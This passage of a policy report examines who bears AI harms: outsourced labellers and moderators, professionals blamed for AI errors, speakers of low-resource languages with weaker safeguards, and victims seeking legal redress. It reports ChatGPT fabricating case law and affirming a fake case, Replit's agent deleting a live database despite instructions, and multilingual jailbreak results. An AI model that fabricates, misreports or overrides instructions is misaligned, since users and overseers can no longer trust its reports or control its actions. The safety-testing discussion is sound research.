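Many security researchers would reply that the same models help defenders, who can search their own code for flaws before a criminal does, and there is good evidence for this. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. AISI used frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform and found a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Repairing such a fault stops any future attacker from exploiting it, whatever model they use.

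The feared surge in attacks had also not happened by September 2026. Martin writes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the talk of danger. That inference is weak, because we would also expect little exploitation if defenders had found the flaws first. The count also excludes the thousands of flaws whose details are still secret, and any attacks that nobody has detected.

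Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, believes that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's program can try something thousands of times, because a successful break-in is obvious and a failed one does the attacker little harm. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can shut down the business. A person therefore has to approve each step and answer for it. His argument explains why AI has sped up finding flaws so much more than fixing them.

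Comparing all attackers with all defenders also hides who gains. Suppose AI cuts break-ins at large companies from 20 a year to 10, while break-ins at small firms and clinics rise from 20 to 30. The total stays at 40, so someone could truthfully report that defenders had kept pace. But the clinics' patients would be worse off, and the large companies' gains would not help them.

The reply is convincing for companies like Mozilla, which have expert staff and early access and may well gain more than they lose. It is much less convincing for a water utility with two IT workers. Chismon says automated defence isn't ready to rely on and advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way", which takes staff the utility doesn't have.

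## Which workers carry the risk?

Some workers carry risk because of their jobs, including the water utility's two IT workers, the maintainers who have to fix flaws that AI finds, the teachers at the Tumbler Ridge school, and the Arup employee whom criminals fooled with fake colleagues. Others help build safeguards by reading and labeling violent or sexual material so that a filter can learn to block it. Workers who have to check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it are themselves a safeguard, and they often take the blame when they miss an error. Job losses from AI that works as intended are a separate issue, because no safeguard has failed.

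### Labelling text for ChatGPT

To train a filter to recognise descriptions of child abuse, people read and label examples. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, for a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, contracts and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen people on the project. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

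| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions at any time |

The workers said they had between two and four minutes for each passage, and that some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Sama said they had almost eight minutes. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the group, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material, which included descriptions of torture, incest and the rape of children. Over 22 shifts, the bonus comes to about 35 cents an hour.

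All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health, and that it had understood that Sama limited their exposure and let them refuse material without penalty. But OpenAI had chosen the material, so it had good reason to check that those protections were in place.

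Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. By then OpenAI had also asked it to collect violent and sexual images, and Sama said the instructions included illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. The cancellation ended the labellers' exposure, but most moved to work that didn't pay the $70 bonus and others lost their jobs. One said they had told managers that the project was "a way to provide for our families".

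Kenyans who train AI were still underpaid after that contract ended, according to *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Koebler reports that some workers now organise through a Data Labelers Association.

### How common is the psychological harm?

Four interviews are too few to show how often this work makes people ill. The best recent evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos may stay online. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and two thirds had dealt with child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and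 48% above the cut-off for depression.

Questionnaires can overstate how many people have PTSD. The same researchers also interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area. Five scored above the PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed only one with the disorder. If that ratio held abroad, about 9 of the 166 would have PTSD instead of 43, though a ratio based on five people could easily be wrong. The interviewers found much more severe symptoms among the moderators than among 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Those labellers sorted ordinary content, so their better results are weak evidence about people who label descriptions of murder.

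Selection bias could have raised or lowered the figures. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about mental health, but those who suffered most may already have quit.

More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while nearly four in five of those abroad earned $30,000 or less. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to score above the PTSD cut-off. Good pay may therefore do little to prevent the harm, but it makes it easier to afford a therapist or leave the job.

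Employers can reduce the risk in other ways. In the larger survey, hours spent on distressing content did not predict the severity of moderators' symptoms. Moderators who told fewer people about their work had worse PTSD and depression symptoms, and those who rated their workplace culture as poor were more depressed. These are correlations, and depression could also make a workplace seem worse. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure and more supportive teams. They also warn that similar risks are emerging for red-teamers, who try to make AI systems produce harmful output.

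### Why better filters can mean more exposure

Filters probably reduce the total amount of the worst material that people see, but the workers who remain may each see more of it. *Locating Risk* (2025) argues that as software takes over routine labelling, employers give human workers the more sensitive tasks, such as labelling accounts of trauma or simulating harmful behaviour to test a model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 100,000 items a day, of which 5,000 are harmful. At first people review everything. Then the company installs a filter that handles the clear cases and sends reviewers only the 4,000 it can't classify with confidence, half of which are harmful. Each reviewer still checks 200 items a day.

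| | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Items that people review | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful items among them | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 500 | 20 |
| Harmful items per reviewer | 10 | 100 |

The filter cuts total human exposure to harmful items by 60%, but each remaining reviewer sees ten times as many of them as before. The company could avoid this by keeping 200 reviewers and giving them harmless work for most of the day, but it would lose much of the filter's savings.

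Stricter safeguards also create work of this kind. If OpenAI lowers its threshold for flagging conversations, as it promised to consider after Tumbler Ridge, more conversations about killing will reach its reviewers. Most will be false alarms, but the reviewers will have to read them to find out.

### The contractor in the middle

A worker who wants compensation usually has a contract with an outsourcing firm, and that firm may not last. In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to the American broadcaster WHIO. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama was winding down by November and blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Anyone who wins a case against Sama will have to compete with those creditors for what is left.

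The workers' better hope is to sue the client. Former Facebook moderators have been in court against both Sama and Meta since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support. According to BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, Meta argues that it never employed them and that a Kenyan labour court has no power over a foreign company. Meta lost an appeal on the second point in September 2024 (Musambi, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*). In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

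These workers moderated social media, so their cases don't directly concern ChatGPT. But OpenAI gave much the same answer about its labellers, saying that Sama managed their pay and care. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, Ngugi (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, is calling for compensation and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry. The group objects that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits distances itself, and Sama's liquidation makes that objection much stronger.

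### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human worker can end up taking the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

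Elish's idea applies only where the person had little real control. Someone who could easily have prevented the harm and did not bother is at fault.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber for weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

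She could have braked, so she had some control, but Uber had asked her to do something people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. A company that relies on such a watcher should expect lapses.

The person closest to a failure does not always take the blame. Richards and colleagues note that the public usually blames the driver when a car with automated features crashes, but that journalists blamed Tesla when cars using its Autopilot system kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. One careless driver could not plausibly explain a series of similar crashes.

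### Lawyers, doctors and programmers

Courts have punished lawyers more visibly than any other profession for AI errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes. The judge fined the two and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. In 2025, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and filed the result without reading it.

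*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) is closer to Elish's idea, because the law firm had supplied the AI tool. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who used it $3,000 and two colleagues who had signed the document $1,000 each. Even so, any of the three could have looked up the cases it cited in a few minutes.

Sometimes the employer pays. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 after a report it wrote for the government with help from an OpenAI model turned out to contain invented references.

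| Event | Who answered for it | What the AI developer is known to have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Safety driver, three years' probation | A settlement with the family |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 | Nothing |
| California appeal | One lawyer, $10,000 | Nothing |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Three lawyers, $5,000 in total | Nothing |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte, a partial refund | Nothing |

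In its terms, OpenAI tells users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The fines likewise fall on the professionals who use the text rather than on OpenAI, which supplies it.

Software companies have responded differently when their coding agents caused damage. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, although he had told it to change nothing, Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused an outage by deleting and rebuilding part of a cloud service, but Amazon called it user error because an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon announced no punishment, but it had an interest in blaming the user, since it had built the tool, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions.

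Medicine seems to have produced far fewer public penalties, perhaps because malpractice claims take years and often end in private settlements. But doctors often have less control than lawyers, because they can't look up the right answer. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a hospital in Michigan. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one in eight of those it flagged had the condition. Richards and colleagues quote the developer of such a program, who responded to criticism by saying that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model". The program is much simpler than a frontier model, but a nurse can't adjust either one.

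Doctors may also face blame for disagreeing with a system that turns out to be right. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI even when she doubts it, and she may still be held responsible if the AI is wrong.

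### Are professionals paid to check?

Judges rightly have little patience with lawyers who blame ChatGPT. Clients pay lawyers to get the law right, and lawyers were responsible for what they signed long before AI, even when a junior colleague had drafted it. If OpenAI paid the fines, lawyers would have less reason to check ChatGPT's output, and their clients would be worse off.

This argument depends on the worker having enough time to check. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Her hospital buys an AI system and raises the target to 80. She now has six minutes per scan and is still responsible for every one. The hospital gains from the extra scans, while she carries more risk of a lawsuit.

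She may not have had a choice either. If the user is whoever chooses the system, the hospital is the user and she is closer to a bystander, even though she sits in front of the screen. A fair rule would punish workers only for errors they had the time, information and authority to catch, and hold the employer responsible for the rest. Under that rule, the lawyers deserved their fines, but many hospital staff would not deserve punishment.

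### Why these harms go unreported

Incident records have a separate category for employees but contain little about them. Richards and colleagues, who count an employee as someone "harmed while undertaking a role", found harm to employees in fewer incidents than harm to the public, users or vulnerable people. A lawyer fined by a court over ChatGPT's mistakes may be counted as a user instead. Sama's labellers fit the records even less well, because their distress built up over months and came from making a safeguard, before anyone had used ChatGPT.

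Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. The four workers Perrigo interviewed in 2023 spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants who examined a labelling project pointed out that gay or transgender workers in countries hostile to them may be unable to explain their distress without endangering themselves. Four participants can't show how common this is, but such silence would keep some of the worst cases out of any survey.

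Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* compared with their filings to investors. Amazon's 150 incidents included injuries to workers as well as failures that affected users, and the company had warned of the relevant type of risk in its filings for only 8 of them. This may be because a single injury is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size.

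Blaming workers for an AI system's mistakes makes the problem worse. An employee who expects blame has good reason to correct a mistake quietly, and then neither her employer nor the developer learns that the system made it.

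## Which countries carry risk without a matching share of the benefits?

The Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI's filter helped protect ChatGPT users worldwide. Whether Kenya gets a fair return depends partly on how many Kenyans use such products, how well the safeguards work in Swahili, and how much harm people abroad do to Kenyans with the same technology. Adoption figures now cover most countries, but tests of safeguards outside English are few and small, and there is no reliable estimate of how much harm AI does in each country.

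### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain than the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported. Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

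Microsoft also compares the Global North (roughly the rich countries) with the Global South (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The first-quarter figures below come from Microsoft (2026) and the second-quarter figures from IT之家.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12.1 | 12.6 |
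| North divided by South | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South widened by half a percentage point, but the ratio barely changed because use in the South grew slightly faster from a lower base. If these averages are weighted by population, they imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age adults live in the North. The South would then have about two thirds of all AI users and more than four fifths of the people who don't use AI, whom it can harm only as bystanders.

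Countries differ widely in how much they use Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's use with what its working-age population would predict. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as predicted, Indonesia 0.36 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. By July 2026 Australia had taken the lead, with more than six times its expected use (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Anthropic (2026) also found that use was becoming more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45%.

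Income explains much of this pattern, but language matters too. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), found that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Microsoft also attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to better performance in Asian languages.

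People in some countries can't buy the leading models. As of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Chinese users have domestic alternatives such as DeepSeek, so the restriction hurts them less than it would hurt people in a country with no developers of its own.

### Are safeguards weaker in other languages?

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples, most of which are in English. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) warned in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* that English-centred training and testing may leave gaps in other languages. The risk is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from.

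*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test of AI models by government institutes from eight countries and the EU. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts across ten languages, including French, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get past a model's training. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked them.

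The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. With such a large gap between models, a Kenyan company that chooses a free model on its English test results could end up with a much less safe product than it expected, though the gap does not show that Swahili speakers are worse protected than English speakers.

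*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, responded to the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%), with rates ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

The true English rate may not be zero, since a model that failed 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 75 prompts without a failure. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Software did both the translation and the scoring, and its errors might explain some of the difference. The Yoruba rate was 24% for one group of prompts, but that figure rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

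Filters have the same weakness. The note cites 2026 research in which filters designed mainly for English performed much worse on prompts that researchers had fully adapted to African languages. This weakens the case for stacking safeguards, which works best when the layers miss different things. If both layers were trained mostly on English, both are more likely to miss a request in Yoruba.

The safety gap between English and low-resource languages has narrowed a great deal in newer models. In a 2024 study, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of a set of dangerous requests in Swahili. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that only DeepSeek's model exceeded 10% in any language, with rates of 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu. Every model in the newer study still had its lowest rate in English. The improvement suggests that developers can fix much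 of the problem when they work on it.

### Comparing benefit with exposure

The table shows adoption figures alongside test results for a language that many people in each country speak. South Africa's adoption figure is for the first quarter of 2026 and comes from IT-Online. A dash means the sources above give no figure.

| Country | Adults using generative AI | Claude use relative to population | Unsafe answers in tests |
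|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% | 4.6 | 0% (English, Llama) |
| United States | 33.0% | – | 0% (English, Llama) |
| South Africa | 23.1% | – | 17.4% (Zulu, DeepSeek) |
| India | – | 0.27 | 10.7% (Bengali, Llama) |
| Nigeria | – | 0.2 | 6.7% to 10.7% (Yoruba, Llama) |

The safeguards failed more often in the languages of countries that use AI less. But many South Africans, Indians and Nigerians use chatbots in English and get the same protection as Americans. The weaker safeguards mostly affect people in these countries who don't speak English and are often poorer.

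The table also can't show which country suffers most. Americans have more money to steal and more personal data online, so criminals may target them more often, and a country with more users will have more users in crisis. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people in poorer countries who speak low-resource languages get less use out of AI and weaker protection when they do use it.

### Why a ban doesn't stop the harm

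A weak safeguard in one language can harm people who don't speak it. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that safety training can work less well outside English. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model helped somebody make a biological weapon because its refusals were weak in Bengali, the victims could be in any country.

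A country that bans an AI product can still be harmed by it. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, their residents could no longer easily use it to undress women in photographs, but users elsewhere could still do this to photographs of Indonesian women. Withholding a product from a country also does not reliably stop people there from using it to harm others. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, yet a Chinese state group used it to attack about 30 organisations.

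Suppose half the AI-assisted fraud against a country's residents comes from abroad. Even a perfectly enforced ban on an AI product would not stop that half, and residents would lose all the benefits of using it. In practice a ban would probably stop less than half, because local criminals could download an open-weight model. A ban makes more sense when the harm falls mainly on the country's own users, such as teenagers in crisis.

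### Where can victims sue?

Suppose a company in California develops a model, a criminal in a second country uses it, and the victim lives in a third. The victim has to find out which country's courts will hear the case, which country's law applies and whether anyone can enforce the judgment. British Columbia could afford to sue OpenAI in San Francisco, but most individual victims in Malawi or Laos could not.

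Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an open-weight model from the United States, gives out false health information. A patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. If the local company is a small start-up, the claim may be worth little.

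Tran draws four ideas that could apply to AI from how other industries compensate victims across borders. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Channelling directs all claims to one party that the law names in advance, so victims don't have to work out who in a long supply chain was at fault. A compensation fund collects money beforehand and pays victims from it. Under international risk-sharing, several countries share losses too large for one to cover.

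Treaties on nuclear accidents combine several ways of compensating victims. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. Tran describes three layers of compensation: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries together. An accident that caused €1.3 billion in damage would use up the first two layers and take €100 million from the third.

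The nuclear liability system, in which neighboring states have agreed to share the cost of an accident, would be hard to copy for AI. A reactor stays in one place and has one operator. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, so under the same design American taxpayers could have to pay for AI-enabled fraud in Kenya, which Congress is unlikely to accept. Minimum liability sums like those in the Paris Convention could also shut out countries with small insurance markets. The Vienna Convention, a separate nuclear treaty, lets each country set its own limit, which makes it easier to join but gives victims unequal protection.

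Channelling liability also requires choosing which party to hold liable. Tran points out that many companies that put AI into products are too small to absorb a large loss, especially in poorer countries. The few companies that train frontier models have far more money and control over the trained refusals, so they are the better choice for products they run themselves. The case for choosing them is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or stop what people do with a downloaded copy.

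The closest precedent for poorer countries is compensation for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which international schemes paid without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones and states with weak courts. But vaccine makers had a reason to want those schemes, because lawsuits in dozens of countries could have slowed supply. AI companies already sell in most of the world without such schemes. Tran also warns that a scheme funded by governments would leave the public to cover the losses while the companies kept the profits.

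A fund that developers pay into would avoid that problem, and it might help victims who can't identify the model that harmed them. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an AI injury, and victims of a cloned voice can rarely prove that the voice was fake. Tran does not propose a design and doubts that governments will agree on one soon, given the rivalry between the United States and China.

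### Who helps to set the rules?

Countries without a frontier developer can take part in some of the international work on AI safety. Governments and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the safety report by Bengio and colleagues. Its contributor list includes 29 countries, three of them African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The experts gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations, so a seat on the panel does not give a country any say over a developer's decisions.

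In a foreword to that report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that safety for the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and to how ready its institutions are. He also calls for fair access to computing power and data. Those priorities differ from the report's main subject, the new risks that come with the most capable models.

Kenya was the only African country in the joint language test, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classes its role as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the models on its own platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis, while Kenya annotated the Swahili answers. "Extractive" seems too harsh, because the institutes discussed the categories of harm together, and Kenyan staff wrote the Swahili chapter and are named as co-authors. The paper acknowledges that its framework fits several cases imperfectly. But its point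 about power is fair, because whoever builds the test largely decides which failures it can find. A Kenyan team working from scratch, for example, might have given mobile-payment fraud its own category.

A country's influence also depends on how much a developer would lose by ignoring it. The EU can ban nudification apps and expect large companies to comply, because few of them want to lose the European market. Malawi could pass the same law with much less effect. OpenAI promised to set up a direct line with Canadian police, but only after a mass shooting and intense pressure from Canada's government. A smaller country would find it harder to get a similar promise, even if its people were in as much danger.

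### What incident records miss outside English

The AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English sources, which is a bigger problem for comparing countries than for comparing users with bystanders. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a year. If the database records 5% of the cases in the first and 0.5% in the second, it will show 50 and 5, and the second country will look ten times safer.

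The gaps in incident records probably aren't random. English-language newspapers are less likely to report a fraud carried out in Yoruba, which is also one of the languages in which tests have found weaker safeguards. The records may therefore be least complete where safeguards are weakest, so a low count of incidents in a country should not reassure its government or a developer that the safeguards work there.

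Some harm goes unrecorded because nobody nearby is looking for it. Much of what the public knows about the breach of Mexico's tax records comes from an Israeli security company, even though Mexico is a large country with plenty of press coverage in English. If hackers breached a smaller country's tax records in the same way and no foreign company investigated, the public might never find out that they had used AI.

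### The cost of withholding models

A developer worried about weak safeguards might keep its models out of poorer countries until it has fixed the safeguards. That would also do harm, because people who can't easily see a doctor, lawyer or teacher may gain the most from a cheap substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms in a year, and that bad answers seriously harm 100 of them. Good answers might save 1,000 people from serious illness in a country where doctors are scarce, so withholding the chatbot there would do far more harm than good. It would be safer to withhold it where nearly everyone can see a doctor and good answers might save only 50.

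Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes two examples of such benefits. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its situation report now takes less than an hour instead of up to a full day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

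Anthropic chose these examples itself, and they don't show how many patients got better. But they do show a weakness in the adoption figures, which count only users. The patients in Burkina Faso could benefit from Claude even if they have never used it. Low adoption therefore doesn't prove that a country gains little, because AI can help bystanders as well as harm them.

The benefits don't always require a frontier model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", affordable systems built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages and needs. It adds that weak electricity supplies, poor connectivity and a lack of skills hold many countries back. If so, a poor country might lose little when developers delay the most dangerous abilities of a new model, provided that simpler tools remain available. It would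 lose much more if developers withheld everything, and that would not protect it from people who use the models elsewhere.

If people get better at using AI with practice, countries that start late will also take longer to catch up. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, after accounting for differences such as task, model and country. But practice may not explain the difference, because Claude judged which conversations succeeded and people who did badly may have stopped using it. Anthropic also notes that early adopters with technical, high-value uses still dominate in poorer countries, so in Nigeria a programmer in Lagos is likely to benefit well before a farmer who speaks only Yoruba.

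## Who pays after the harm is done?

When an AI system harms someone, the victim usually bears the loss first. A grandmother tricked by a cloned voice into sending her savings loses the money that day, whatever a court decides later. Others then take on some of the loss. Her bank may refund part of it, a public health service treats the injured, and British Columbia's taxpayers are paying for Tumbler Ridge's new school. The person who did the harm often can't be made to pay, because they are dead, like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, or never identified, like many fraudsters. For a large loss, that leaves the companies that built and deployed the AI system.

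### What must a bystander prove?

In the United States, Canada and Britain, a bystander who sues a developer for negligence has to prove four things: that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind courts compensate. She has to show that her version of the facts is more likely true than not.

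Breach is hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. Causation can be harder still, because victims generally recover nothing unless they show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a company carelessly fails to make a police report that would have had a 40% chance of preventing an attack, and the attack costs its victims $100 million. The company owes nothing because the attack would probably have happened anyway. If the chance had been 60%, it would owe the full $100 million. A company that made ten such mistakes at 40% would on average have let four preventable attacks happen and paid for none of them. Some courts award partial damages for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases.

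Victims must also prove damage. Courts readily compensate a broken leg or a burnt house, but are more reluctant when the victim has lost only money or fears what someone will do with her leaked address. Many people in the Mexican tax records could therefore fail at this step even if they passed the first three.

A bystander who wins in court may not collect the full award. In California, a negligent defendant pays all of the victim's financial losses but only its own share of the damages for grief and pain. If a jury awarded a family $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for grief, and put 20% of the blame on the developer and 80% on a dead attacker, the developer would owe $2.8 million. The attacker's estate would owe the other $7.2 million and probably couldn't pay it.

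A victim who claims that a product was defective doesn't have to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court opened such claims to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car's drive shaft fell out and the car hit another vehicle. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a car before they buy it. Someone harmed by a chatbot would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that its design was defective.

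### When must a company protect strangers?

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The main exception is for those who have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state later limited the duty to serious threats against people the therapist can reasonably identify.

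OpenAI has a good argument that it is not in a therapist's position, because a therapist has training and a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. But the argument is weaker once an employee has read a user's conversations and decided what to do about them, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Even then, the families might have to show that the conversations pointed to identifiable victims.

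The families have another argument that OpenAI owed a duty if ChatGPT itself made the danger worse. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court held the station liable without requiring a special relationship, because the station's own broadcasts had created the risk. The content of the Tumbler Ridge chats could therefore affect whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty at all. The families can rely on *Weirum* if ChatGPT's replies encouraged the attack; otherwise, they need something like the therapist's duty.

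### Free speech and platform immunity

OpenAI's argument that chatbot conversations are protected speech has some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia as a defective product, after two people who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a contract-killing manual that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, a concession OpenAI would not make.

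Judge Conway, who heard Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, wrote in 2025 that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Free speech seems a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns how its employees handled a warning.

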